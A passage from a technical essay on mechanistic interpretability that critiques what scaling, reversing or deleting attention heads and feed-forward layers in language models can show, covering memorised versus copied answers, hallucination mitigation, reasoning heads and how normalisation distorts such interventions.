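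Normally the model gives the memorised capital more often for countries that appear often in its training data. This pattern vanished when the researchers reversed the head, which they took as a sign of success. The result is weaker evidence that the head is in control than it seems, because only 4% of replies still gave the memorised capital, leaving little room for the rate to differ between countries.

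The results show that head 15.7 contributes to the choice between the two cities, and that scaling it can control that choice in one direction on one form of prompt. They don't show whether the head is necessary, because Yu and colleagues report results on the full set only for the chosen scaling factors, not for deleting the head. The seven-point gain from scaling it up is poor evidence that the head is sufficient.

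### The objection from negative factors

Premise 5 is the hardest to defend at α = −0.7. This factor subtracts 1.7 copies of the head's output from the residual stream, because r′ = r + (α − 1)c. Subtracting the first copy removes the head's normal contribution. Subtracting the remaining 0.7 adds the opposite of the head's signal, which the head would not have written on that prompt.

Suppose Warsaw's logit exceeds London's by 3 and the head accounts for 2 of that lead. Counting direct effects only, deleting the head leaves Warsaw ahead by 1, so the answer doesn't change. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 instead lowers the lead by 3.4 and changes the answer to London. With a negative enough factor, even a head that contributes almost nothing can change the answer. If it accounts for 0.1 of the lead, a factor of −30 lowers the lead by 3.1. The experiment then measures the head's leverage,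 or how far scaling it can push the answer, rather than how much the model relies on it in normal use.

A model that had only lost access to the memorised capital could still answer "London" by copying it from the prompt. The fact that reversing the head produced a specific, sensible alternative instead of nonsense is therefore only weak evidence against random damage.

A better reply is to treat the negative factor as one point on a curve. If deleting the head moves the behaviour one way, strengthening it moves the behaviour the other way, and a factor of −0.7 continues the trend, then the head's ordinary output does affect the behaviour, and the negative factor only makes the effect easier to see. The published figures for head 15.7 cover too few points to check this, but later work on two heads in GPT-2 small reports enough.

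Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the true answer on only about 4% of them. Direct attribution showed that heads 10.7 and 11.10 did most to favour the true answer over the false one. Ortu and colleagues multiplied a single attention weight in each head, the one from the last position to the false answer, "Google", rather than scaling the head's whole output. They applied the factor after the softmax, so the other weights did not change. A factor of 5 therefore added four extra copies of whatever the head carries from "Google" to the end of the prompt, and true answers rose to 50%. Deleting both heads cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

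Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment with more factors:

| Factor on the attention to the false answer | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

True answers become more common as the factor rises from 0 to 10, and none of the factors is negative. Campregher and colleagues also scaled random heads in the same layers. In four random draws, the model mostly kept giving false answers at factors up to 10. At larger factors, it sometimes gave answers that were neither true nor the stated falsehood. So the effect depends on the particular heads chosen, although random heads may write much smaller vectors than those heads do.

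The simple form of the objection fails for these two heads, since removing their normal signal reduces the number of true answers. But the table also shows that leverage can be much larger than normal function. Raising the factor from 0 to 1 adds about 350 true answers in 10,000, and amplifying the signal beyond its normal level adds over 4,600 more. Only the first figure describes how GPT-2 ordinarily answers these prompts, because the second depends on a researcher's intervention.

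### Do these heads recall facts or block copying?

A graded curve shows that a head matters and in which direction, but not what the head does. Both heads attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its logit, but hardly promoted the true answer, "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had expected heads that favour the true answer to draw on the subject, "iPhone".

This matches what *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) had already found about head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this operation, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This is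 much better evidence of the head's normal function than a scaling result, because it covers ordinary text and specifies when the head acts and what it writes.

The head's normal output thus already lowers the logit of the word it reads. Amplifying that output suppresses copying further, and a negative factor would encourage copying. The sign of α therefore doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses an answer, and neither does the logit difference.

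Campregher and colleagues asked whether such heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. They replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth, giving "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying a head that suppressed only falsehoods should not reduce accuracy on these prompts. But the share of correct answers fell steadily as the factor rose, to below 90% in GPT-2 at a factor of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B it also fell below 70% at 10, and the model mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. These results show that the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

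Much of GPT-2's apparent gain in factual recall was probably copying from a different part of the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". At a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the truth nor the stated falsehood. Pythia-6.9B did better on prompts without such hints, where its rate of true answers rose from about 30% to about 40%, so it seems to recall some facts once the false answer is suppressed.

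Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found the same leak independently. After scaling in GPT-2, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject areas (cars, computers, and internet and telecoms), and in the first two nearly all the prompts were about which company makes a product. Rewording the prompt could also raise the share of true answers as much as scaling the heads did. When the second sentence was turned into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 chose the true answer 49.8% of the time with no intervention, compared with 46% when the heads were scaled on the original wording. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two sets of prompts were not identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the main head behind the false answer or multiplying the two main heads behind the true one by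 5 raised true answers only from 15% to 22%.

A head's role can even reverse with the type of prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, zeroed individual heads in a small Gemma model given prompts with false statements about capitals. Zeroing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 when the prompt stated the falsehood in one sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph supported the falsehood. Two of the four heads with the largest effect on one-sentence prompts reversed in this way.

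Averages can hide such reversals. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its mean contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

These findings suggest that head 15.7 may instead lower London's logit and do little for Warsaw's, though none of the later studies tested this. Direct attribution would still label such a head a memory head. Reversing it would encourage copying, which fits both the jump in in-context answers and the sudden appearance of answers that restate the prompt's sentence. Amplifying it would suppress London without promoting Warsaw, which fits the weak effect of amplification. The CounterFact result fits this reading less well, because reversing a head that suppresses copying in general should have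 produced more in-context answers there too. The head might suppress only the copying of place names, but that would not explain the rise in invalid answers. Measuring the two cities' logits separately and repeating the test with true statements in the prompt would help test this reading.

Even if head 15.7 does promote memorised capitals, there may be little memorised information for it to amplify by the time it acts. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) examined models whose memorised knowledge conflicted with a supplied text. When the researchers stopped the words naming the subject from attending to that text, the models shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. Their explanation is that early attention to the text normally suppresses the feed-forward layers that would otherwise retrieve the fact. Yu and colleagues had similarly suggested that scaling attention heads alone may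 not restore memorised answers, because earlier work had traced stored facts to the feed-forward layers.

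## Scaling attention compared with scaling feed-forward layers

If memorised facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers, those layers and the attention layers should favour different answers when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact. Given a prompt that says the capital of Poland is London, attention heads would copy "London" and feed-forward layers would supply "Warsaw". Researchers test this by weakening or strengthening each kind of layer and checking which answer becomes more likely.

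The contrast is most convincing when each intervention does more harm to a different behaviour. Suppose that scaling down some attention heads lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on questions that require copying and 5 points on questions that require recall, while scaling down some feed-forward layers lowers it by 5 points on copying and 30 on recall. A difference in the size of the interventions could not produce this pattern by itself, because the larger one would do more harm on both kinds of question. The comparison is much weaker when only one behaviour is measured. A loss of 30 points from one intervention and 5 from the other may only mean that the first was larger, and it is hard to make an intervention on attention equal in size to one on a feed-forward layer.

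### Copying heads and feed-forward layers in hallucination

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) applied the contrast to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Models sometimes contradict a correct document. Sun and colleagues suspected that feed-forward layers were adding too much memorised knowledge and that "copying heads" were failing to carry over the document's content.

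The ReDeEP paper studied Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a set of responses that human annotators had checked for hallucinations. It used the attention heads' weights to identify copying heads, which raise the logit of whatever token they read. For each feed-forward layer, it converted the residual stream just before and just after the layer into next-token probabilities, and called the difference between the two distributions the parametric knowledge score. In the later layers, this score was higher for hallucinated responses. The paper labelled the layers whose scores correlated most strongly with hallucination "knowledge FFNs".

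To test causality, Sun and colleagues replaced the pre-softmax attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random draws from a standard normal distribution, and multiplied the outputs of the top five knowledge feed-forward layers by 10. As controls, they applied the same interventions to the nearest other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. In both cases, disturbing the chosen components raised the model's loss on truthful responses significantly more than disturbing the controls.

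A higher loss means the model gave the truthful text a lower probability. The probability may have shifted to a memorised falsehood, as the hypothesis predicts, or the model may have started to produce nonsense. Sun and colleagues did not count hallucinations under these interventions. A more direct test would measure the probability of the memorised answer and check whether it rises as the probability of the truthful answer falls.

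The two interventions also cannot show which kind of layer matters more. Random scores spread a head's attention almost evenly. Over a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the largest weight would typically be about 1.5%, so the head would write something close to the average of all the value vectors, much as in a mean ablation. Multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by 10 instead amplifies its signal, which dilutes every other component's contribution after normalisation. The interventions also differ in scope, because 32 heads are 3% of the model's 1,024, whereas five feed-forward layers are 16% of its 32. Within each kind of component, the matched controls rule out depth as the explanation, but Sun and colleagues did not match them for output size.

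Another weakness of the attention test is that it imitates the less common kind of failure. Sun and colleagues found that when the model hallucinated, the heads had attended to the right passage in 77.5% of cases, and concluded that the model usually loses the information later. Random attention scores instead make the heads attend to the wrong places.

Their mitigation, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), scales the components in the opposite direction. At each new token, it computes a hallucination score. If the score passes a threshold, it multiplies the copying heads' outputs by a factor above 1 and the knowledge layers' outputs by a factor below 1. The factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on a second dataset. Although the factors in each pair are reciprocals, they change the outputs by different proportions. A factor of 5 adds four times a head's original output, while a factor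 of 0.2 removes only four-fifths of a layer's.

GPT-4o then compared answers generated with and without AARF, and somewhat favoured those with it. This comparison is closer to the behaviour of interest than the loss was, but it wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline". AARF also changes both kinds of component at once, so its success doesn't show whether the heads, the feed-forward layers or the combination made the difference. Running AARF with each of its two factors alone would help separate these possibilities.

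### Boosting attention or removing feed-forward outputs

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a crossed design in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They generated a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions and altered it in two ways. In the copying version, they replaced the answer with a plausible alternative, such as New York instead of Seattle as the home of the Space Needle, and the model answered from the passage. In the memory version, they replaced the answer with something unrelated, such as a dash, and the model answered from memory.

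They then replaced components' outputs with outputs from a corrupted prompt while holding later components at their normal values, which isolates the direct effect on the answer. They tested Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. Replacing about 10 heads pushed the average probability of the copied answer below 5%, but it took more than 30 heads to have a large effect on memorised answers. Feed-forward layers mattered more for memorised answers in all three models. The effects therefore roughly cross, with the clear exception that replacing the last feed-forward layer alone in Llama-3-8B cut the probability of the copied answer to about 10%.

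Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model answer from the passage instead of from memory, using the memory version of the questions. They first multiplied the highest attention score within the passage by 10 before the softmax, in every head of three attention layers, and the model gave the passage's token on 92% of questions. In a separate experiment, they removed the outputs of the feed-forward layers most involved in recall, and the model gave the passage's token on 68%. The main text calls this mean ablation, but according to the appendix, the outputs were set to zero, and only on the layers' direct path to the logits, so later components still received the normal outputs.

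The difference between 92% and 68% doesn't show that attention has more control. The factor of 10 multiplies an attention score, so its effect on the head's output depends on the original score. If a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the top score by 10 raises that token's weight from 0.67 to almost 1, which increases its contribution by half. A token that started with a weight of 0.05 could contribute up to 20 times as much. If the highest score were negative, multiplying it by 10 would lower it. Another reason for caution is that Basu and colleagues chose 10 because it steered the model best.

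Boosting the attention score also specifies which token to copy, while removing feed-forward outputs adds no such information. The 68% is therefore the more interesting figure, because it suggests that the heads were already carrying the passage's token but the memorised answer outweighed it. However, in the published examples that token is a dash, which a damaged model might produce for other reasons. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen feed-forward layers would show how often this happens. Basu and colleagues ran a random comparison when they deleted the copying components, and it caused a smaller drop in accuracy, but they report none for the switching experiments.

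### Factors found by optimisation

In these studies the researchers chose the components first and the factor afterwards. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, instead let an optimiser choose where to scale and by how much. They give every layer and token position its own learned number a and multiply the activation there by

1 + βa

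where β sets the direction of the whole intervention. At β = 1 the model should prefer the correct answer, and at β = −1 the wrong one. If a is 0.5, the factor is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If a is 0, the activation never changes.

Training maximises the sum of three terms:

Ψ = E + λ₁F + λ₂M

E is effectiveness. On a capital-city prompt, it is minus the average of

max(0, logit(London) − logit(Warsaw) + m) at β = 1, plus max(0, logit(Warsaw) − logit(London) + m) at β = −1

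so it reaches its maximum of 0 when the intended answer always leads by at least the margin m. F is faithfulness, meaning that the intervention should leave other tokens alone. It is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. Because this divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, flipping the answer always costs something on F. M is minimality, minus the sum of the absolute values of a, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

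Stoehr and colleagues compared these scaling factors with steering vectors, which are learned vectors that the researcher adds to the activations. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and a 19-token prompt, scaling needs one factor for each layer and token position, or 48 × 19 = 912 numbers. A steering vector has 1,600 entries at each of those positions, or 1,459,200 in total. These counts are for interventions on the residual stream itself, which differs from scaling a component. The next layer normalises the stream before using it, which removes the factor, so the scaling has an effect only because later outputs are added to a longer or shorter vector.

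The main comparison scaled the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Small, using the same sort of factor for both. One task was the capital-city conflict from Yu and colleagues' experiment. The other asked the model to complete sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". Stoehr and colleagues varied the weights and the margin, compared the solutions on two goals at a time, and kept those that no other solution beat on both. For effectiveness and faithfulness, about half of these came from scaling and half from steering vectors. For effectiveness and minimality, about 85% came from scaling, partly because they measured minimality by counting the learned numbers above 0.01 in size. A steering vector in GPT-2 Small uses up to 768 of these at a single place.

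With one shared group of settings on the capital-city task, scaling was clearly less effective. The scores below are values of E with no margin, so 0 means that the answer always flipped as intended:

| Intervention | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per place | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Factors computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

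In the variant in the last row, the model computes each factor from the direction of the activation it will multiply, so the factor can differ between prompts. None of the three methods transferred well to a new wording.

A simplified calculation suggests that learned factors are better at finding a way to change the output than at testing a hypothesis about which components matter. Let D be Warsaw's normal lead over London and dₖ component k's direct contribution to it. If we ignore indirect effects and changes in normalisation, the intervention changes the lead by β(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …). Warsaw must win at β = 1 and London at β = −1, so the sum in brackets has to exceed |D|. On a single prompt, the solution with the smallest total |a| puts all the scaling on the component with the largest |dₖ|. If Warsaw leads by 3 and two heads contribute 2 and 1.9, the optimiser can set a slightly above 1.5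 for the first head and leave the second at 0. A map of learned factors would then show no role for the second head, although its role is almost the same as the first's. Training on many prompts and adding the faithfulness term would spread the scaling more widely, but a zero would still be poor evidence that a component is irrelevant.

Scaling has an advantage over adding a steering vector, which can introduce a signal that was never there. A single factor can only resize or reverse a component's existing output, so if scaling flips the answer, that output must already have carried something relevant to it. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the places where they changed the activation's length were more consistent. This gives some reason to trust the locations more than the directions.

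Stoehr and colleagues also note that an effective intervention in one place doesn't rule out equally effective ones elsewhere. One could test this by forbidding the optimiser to scale the components that a hypothesis names. If it still finds an equally good solution, those components are only one of several ways to produce the effect, but if the intervention becomes far less effective, other components can't replace them. Agreement between methods is weaker support for the hypothesis. In Pythia-1.4b, learned factors at the last position largely agreed with direct logit attribution, which picks out Yu and colleagues' memory head, but both methods select components that change the same logit difference.

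### Scaling sets of heads

A behaviour may depend on several heads at once, which is a reason to scale whole sets of heads. Su and colleagues did this with SAMI. They reversed "French" heads and also looked for heads involved in mathematical reasoning. They averaged a model's activations over 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and used this average as the concept vector for choosing five heads.

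Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its GSM8K score from 84.61% to 85.44%, and a factor of 1.2 in Gemma-7B raised its score from 54.36% to 56.71%. These gains amount to about 11 and 31 more correct answers out of 1,319. Su and colleagues chose the factors by a grid search, which tends to favour values that did well by chance. In Llama, the score on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, fell by 1.8 points, more than twice the gain in maths, although the changes in the other abilities they tested were smaller. These results are weak evidence that the five heads control reasoning.

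Their best evidence comes from a vision transformer, which classifies images. For each label, they chose three heads and varied the scaling factor from 1 to −1. The model's accuracy on images with that label fell quickly, reaching 0%, while its average accuracy on the full validation set declined little. Recognition of similar labels sometimes suffered too. This experiment supports a claim of control much better than the gain on GSM8K does, because it tests a range of factors and includes hundreds of other labels that can reveal side effects.

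In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used sets of attention heads to study how further training improves a model's mathematics. They mapped the components active in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning, and called the heads that appeared only afterwards "emergent". They then scaled up the heads at the same positions in the original model to test whether this would reproduce the effects of training.

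Scaling one set of heads by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 56 to 60, but lowered scores on two other competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC. Scaling the same heads by 0.5 raised MATH even more, from 56 to 63, and raised AMC from 38.5 to 42.1, but lowered AIME from 13.3 to 3.3. AIME has only 30 problems, so that drop is from four correct answers to one. Park and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between abilities, but if these heads controlled performance on MATH, strengthening and weakening them should not both raise the score.

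They also compared halving with deletion in Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without an explicit chain of reasoning. They chose heads that were active only when the reasoning was switched off, and tested the model in that mode:

| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 67.4 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 44.9 | 51.0 | 49.4 |
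| MATH | 81.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the score at 0.5 is not between the scores at 0 and 1. Some of this is probably noise, since the model samples its answers at random and the benchmarks are small. Even so, the table does not support a steady dose–response relation.

In another comparison, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, deleting the emergent reasoning heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6. Deleting heads identified from trivia questions lowered the score on every benchmark to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, deleting either set raised the AIME score, from 40.0 to 53.3 and 50.0. The drop in the smaller model is therefore not good evidence that reasoning depends especially on the emergent heads.

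### Opposing parts inside a set or a layer

A set of attention heads can have little combined effect even when the individual heads have large effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to the worked examples in a prompt. Each prompt gave four number pairs labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the numbers add up to more than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang tested heads individually and sorted them into "writers", which favoured the correct label, and "cancellers", which favoured the wrong one. Wang then tested the effect of deleting each group on 500 new prompts.

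In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, the two groups had almost equal and opposite effects. The second and third columns show the change in the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads removed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Accuracy under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
| 8 writers | −0.25 | −0.34 | 49.4% |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 | 61.4% |
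| All 14 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 57.6% |

A researcher who zeroed all 14 heads and measured only the log-probabilities would conclude that the heads had nothing to do with the task. Wang didn't use graded factors, but if the effects are proportional to the change in scale, multiplying the whole set by 0.5 or 2 would change nothing either. The cancellation is less exact than the table suggests. It is only partial under mean ablation, and the joint effect of zeroing was between −0.05 and −0.07 on five other samples of prompts. In the other five combinations of model and task, the writers outweighed the cancellers. The models were also poor at these tasks, with 55% to 61% accuracy on only two possible labels. But removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

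Ranking heads by the size of their effect can miss most of the writers or most of the cancellers. When Wang took the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects in each model, these included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers on one family of rules, and 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers on the other. A head's role can also change with the task. One group of heads that acted as cancellers on the number rules supported the correct answer when the model had to produce antonyms, and deleting the group there lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. It therefore helps to measure the sign of each head's effect on the task being studied before scaling a set of heads.

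A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of thousands of vectors, one for each hidden unit. Multiplying the layer's output by a factor scales all of these vectors together, including any that oppose each other. The layer as a whole may also oppose other components. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the token the model favours, partly offsetting earlier components' contributions.

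Suppose earlier components give Warsaw a lead of 5 over London, and a late feed-forward layer lowers it to 3. If we count only direct effects, deleting the layer raises the lead to 5, and multiplying its output by 10 puts Warsaw 15 behind. The model would answer "London", although the layer may hold no information about London and may simply reduce the lead of whichever answer is ahead.

ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction, but not in which direction. A late layer that suppresses the leading answer can score as highly as one that adds a memorised fact, and multiplying either by 10 could raise the loss on truthful responses. Direct logit attribution could distinguish them by showing whether the layer raises the memorised answer's logit or lowers the logit of the answer in the document.

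## How scaling one component changes activation norms

Multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by 10 increases the norm of the residual stream. The next normalisation layer rescales the stream to a standard size, which shrinks everything in it, including contributions the researcher didn't change. Deleting a component usually reduces the norm, so normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions. As with the heads inside an OLMo 2 layer, a change in behaviour can then come from the scaled component or from the resizing of everything else.

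### Dividing by a length that has changed

Let c be the component's output, and let r now stand for the rest of the stream, so that the normal stream is r + c and the scaled one is r + αc. RMSNorm's divisor is proportional to the length, or norm, of this vector, written ‖r + αc‖, and the same argument holds for the centred vectors in LayerNorm. Leaving out the learned gains and a constant that depends only on the width of the stream, the next component reads

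(r + αc) / ‖r + αc‖

Compared with the normal run, normalisation has multiplied every part of r by

k(α) = ‖r + c‖ / ‖r + αc‖

and the component's own part has changed by a factor of αk(α) instead of α. The lengths come from

‖r + αc‖² = ‖r‖² + 2α(r · c) + α²‖c‖²

Suppose r has length 10, c has length 5 and the two are perpendicular, so that r · c = 0. The normal stream has length √125, or 11.18. Doubling c makes it √200, or 14.14, and k is 0.79. The changes for other factors are:

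| α | Length of the stream | c after normalisation | Everything else after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.18 | Reversed, same size | Unchanged |
| 0 | 10.00 | Gone | +12% |
| 0.5 | 10.31 | −46% | +8% |
| 1 | 11.18 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | 14.14 | +58% | −21% |
| 5 | 26.93 | +108% | −58% |
| 10 | 50.99 | +119% | −78% |

Doubling the component raises its normalised share by 58%, not 100%, and weakens every other contribution by 21%. As α grows, αk(α) approaches ‖r + c‖ / ‖c‖, which is 2.24 here, so no factor can make c more than 2.24 times as strong as usual. A behaviour that levels off at high factors may have reached this limit. The other contributions keep shrinking, and at α = 10 the next component receives little besides c. Reversing a perpendicular component is a drastic change, but it does not alter the stream's length.

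Components are rarely exactly perpendicular to the rest of the stream. With the same lengths and other angles, the results are:

| Angle between c and r | Everything else, when c is deleted | Everything else, when c is doubled | c itself, when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (partly aligned) | +32% | −24% | +53% |
| 90° | +12% | −21% | +58% |
| 120° (partly opposed) | −13% | −13% | +73% |

In this example, when the angle between c and r is 120°, the stream is shortest with the component at its normal strength. Deleting or doubling the component therefore lengthens the stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else more. If c points in the same direction as r, scaling it by any positive factor doesn't affect the next component, because only the stream's length changes and normalisation removes that change. If c points in the opposite direction, doubling it here reduces the stream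 to zero.

A single attention head's output, c, is usually short compared with the rest of the stream, r, and the angle between them matters more than the length of c. If c is a tenth as long as r and perpendicular to it, deleting c strengthens r by only 0.5% after normalization. If the angle is 60°, deleting c strengthens r by 5.4%.

Suppose a researcher multiplies the embedding and every component's output by the same positive α. In a model that normalises each component's input, the first component receives its usual input and computes its usual output, which the researcher then multiplies by α. The same holds for every later component, and the final normalisation removes the factor, so the logits don't change. Doubling one component's output therefore has exactly the same effect on the logits as halving the embedding and every other component's output, so any change in the answer from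 doubling a head would also result from halving everything else.

### What later layers do with the change

The resizing also affects components that ignore c's output, such as a later attention head that reads only from r. If doubling c multiplies r's share by 0.79 at every position, the head's queries and keys both shrink by that factor (assuming no biases), and its attention scores fall to 0.63 of their normal size. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "Poland", "capital" and "The" become 1.25, 0.63 and 0, so the weight on "Poland" falls from 0.67 to 0.55. The value vectors also shrink by 21%. Together, these changes make the head write 35% less of what it reads at "Poland", even though r itself is unchanged. Applying QK-norm to each head would protect the attention scores but not the values.

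The output of feed-forward layers can shrink even more. In a gated layer, a hidden unit with a gate input of 1 would produce 41% less output, because the gate and the up projection both receive a smaller input.

Later components also add their outputs to a stream whose length they cannot detect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and notes that attention and feed-forward layers may contribute too little when the stream is long. This could explain why layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added, but the paper finds that it is not the whole explanation. The tendency is stronger in Gemma 2, where normalising each layer's output should make the stream's length more predictable. It also appears in OLMo 2, whose layers read the stream without normalising it first. An opposing response from the next layer therefore does not by itself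 show that the scaling factor upset the normalisation.

Scaling c has less effect on the stream's length as later layers add to the stream. Suppose the layers after c add perpendicular outputs with a combined length of 20. The final stream then has length 22.9 in the normal run and 24.5 with c doubled, so doubling c shrinks everything else by only 6% at the final normalisation layer, compared with 21% just after c.

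In real models this fading is often strong, because the norm tends to grow roughly exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer through most of the network, or nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. Some models depart from this pattern, and in a few the norm falls across some layers. A plausible reason for the growth is that normalisation removes the scale information a component would need to cancel old information, but the component can always outweigh that information by writing a larger vector.

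Scaling an early component can disturb many of the normalisation layers after it but barely change the last one, while scaling a late component mostly affects the final normalisation. The same scaling factor also has a different relative effect at different depths. For example, a vector of length 5 is half the length of a residual stream of length 10, but only a tenth the length of one of length 50.

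The effect of scaling a component also depends on token position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the first token's norm is close to ten times the other tokens' through much of the network. Most of this growth occurs in the attention step of layer 3, where the norm rises from about 500 to 3,600. Adding an extra copy of some other component's output will hardly change the normalised stream at the first position, even if it changes the stream considerably everywhere else. Many heads place much of their attention on the first token, so an average of k over all positions can misrepresent what those heads read.

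### Confidence without content

The consequences are easier to see at the final normalisation layer, because only the unembedding matrix follows it. Suppose c affects the logits only by changing the length of the stream. Scaling c then multiplies all differences between logits by k. Since k is positive, the order of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even when k is below 1 and more extreme when it is above 1.

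If the logits are 3 for Warsaw, 1 for Kraków and 0 for London, and all other tokens are ignored, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Doubling c (k = 0.79) changes them to 77%, 16% and 7%, and deleting it (k = 1.12) changes them to 88%, 9% and 3%. Warsaw remains the top answer in both cases, but doubling c reduces its logit lead over London from 3 to 2.4, which a researcher could easily mistake for a partial loss of the fact. Any measure that depends on probabilities, such as the loss or the share of sampled answers that are correct, will also change.

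Some components of real models affect the output almost entirely by changing the norm of the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a few neurons, or individual hidden units, in the last feed-forward layer that have unusually large output weights but directly favour almost no token over another. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions' worth of directions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their output lengthens the stream without favouring an answer, so the final normalisation layer scales down all the logits and the model becomes less confident.

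To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once letting the final normalisation's divisor change as usual and once holding it at its normal value. The two measurements differed substantially for six confidence neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the confidence neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed all but a small fraction of the effect. Similar neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

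Stolfo and colleagues argue that these neurons guard against confident mistakes. When text starts to repeat itself, for example, the neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. A change in norm is therefore sometimes part of a component's function, and removing that change from the measurement would leave out that function. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed, so it misses almost all of such a component's effect. Scaling a whole feed-forward layer scales both the facts it supplies and any confidence neurons in it.

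Most components affect both the answer and the norm. If Warsaw normally leads by L and the component's direct contribution to that lead is d, then, with no response from later components, the new lead is

k(α) × [L + (α − 1)d]

Let L be 10 and d be 1, with the perpendicular vectors of lengths 10 and 5 from before. Doubling the component should raise the lead to 11, but multiplying by 0.79 reduces it to 8.7. Deleting the component should lower the lead to 9, but multiplying by 1.12 raises it to 10.06. So although the component supports Warsaw, amplifying it lowers Warsaw's lead and deleting it raises the lead very slightly. The component would seem to oppose Warsaw if we looked only at the logit difference.

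### How much self-repair comes from normalisation

Deletion can cost a model less than the component's direct contribution even when no later component reacts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, noticed that part of what researchers had called self-repair arises in this way. Let S be the final normalisation layer's divisor in the normal run and S′ its value after an ablation. For a head in the last layer, they derive

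change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

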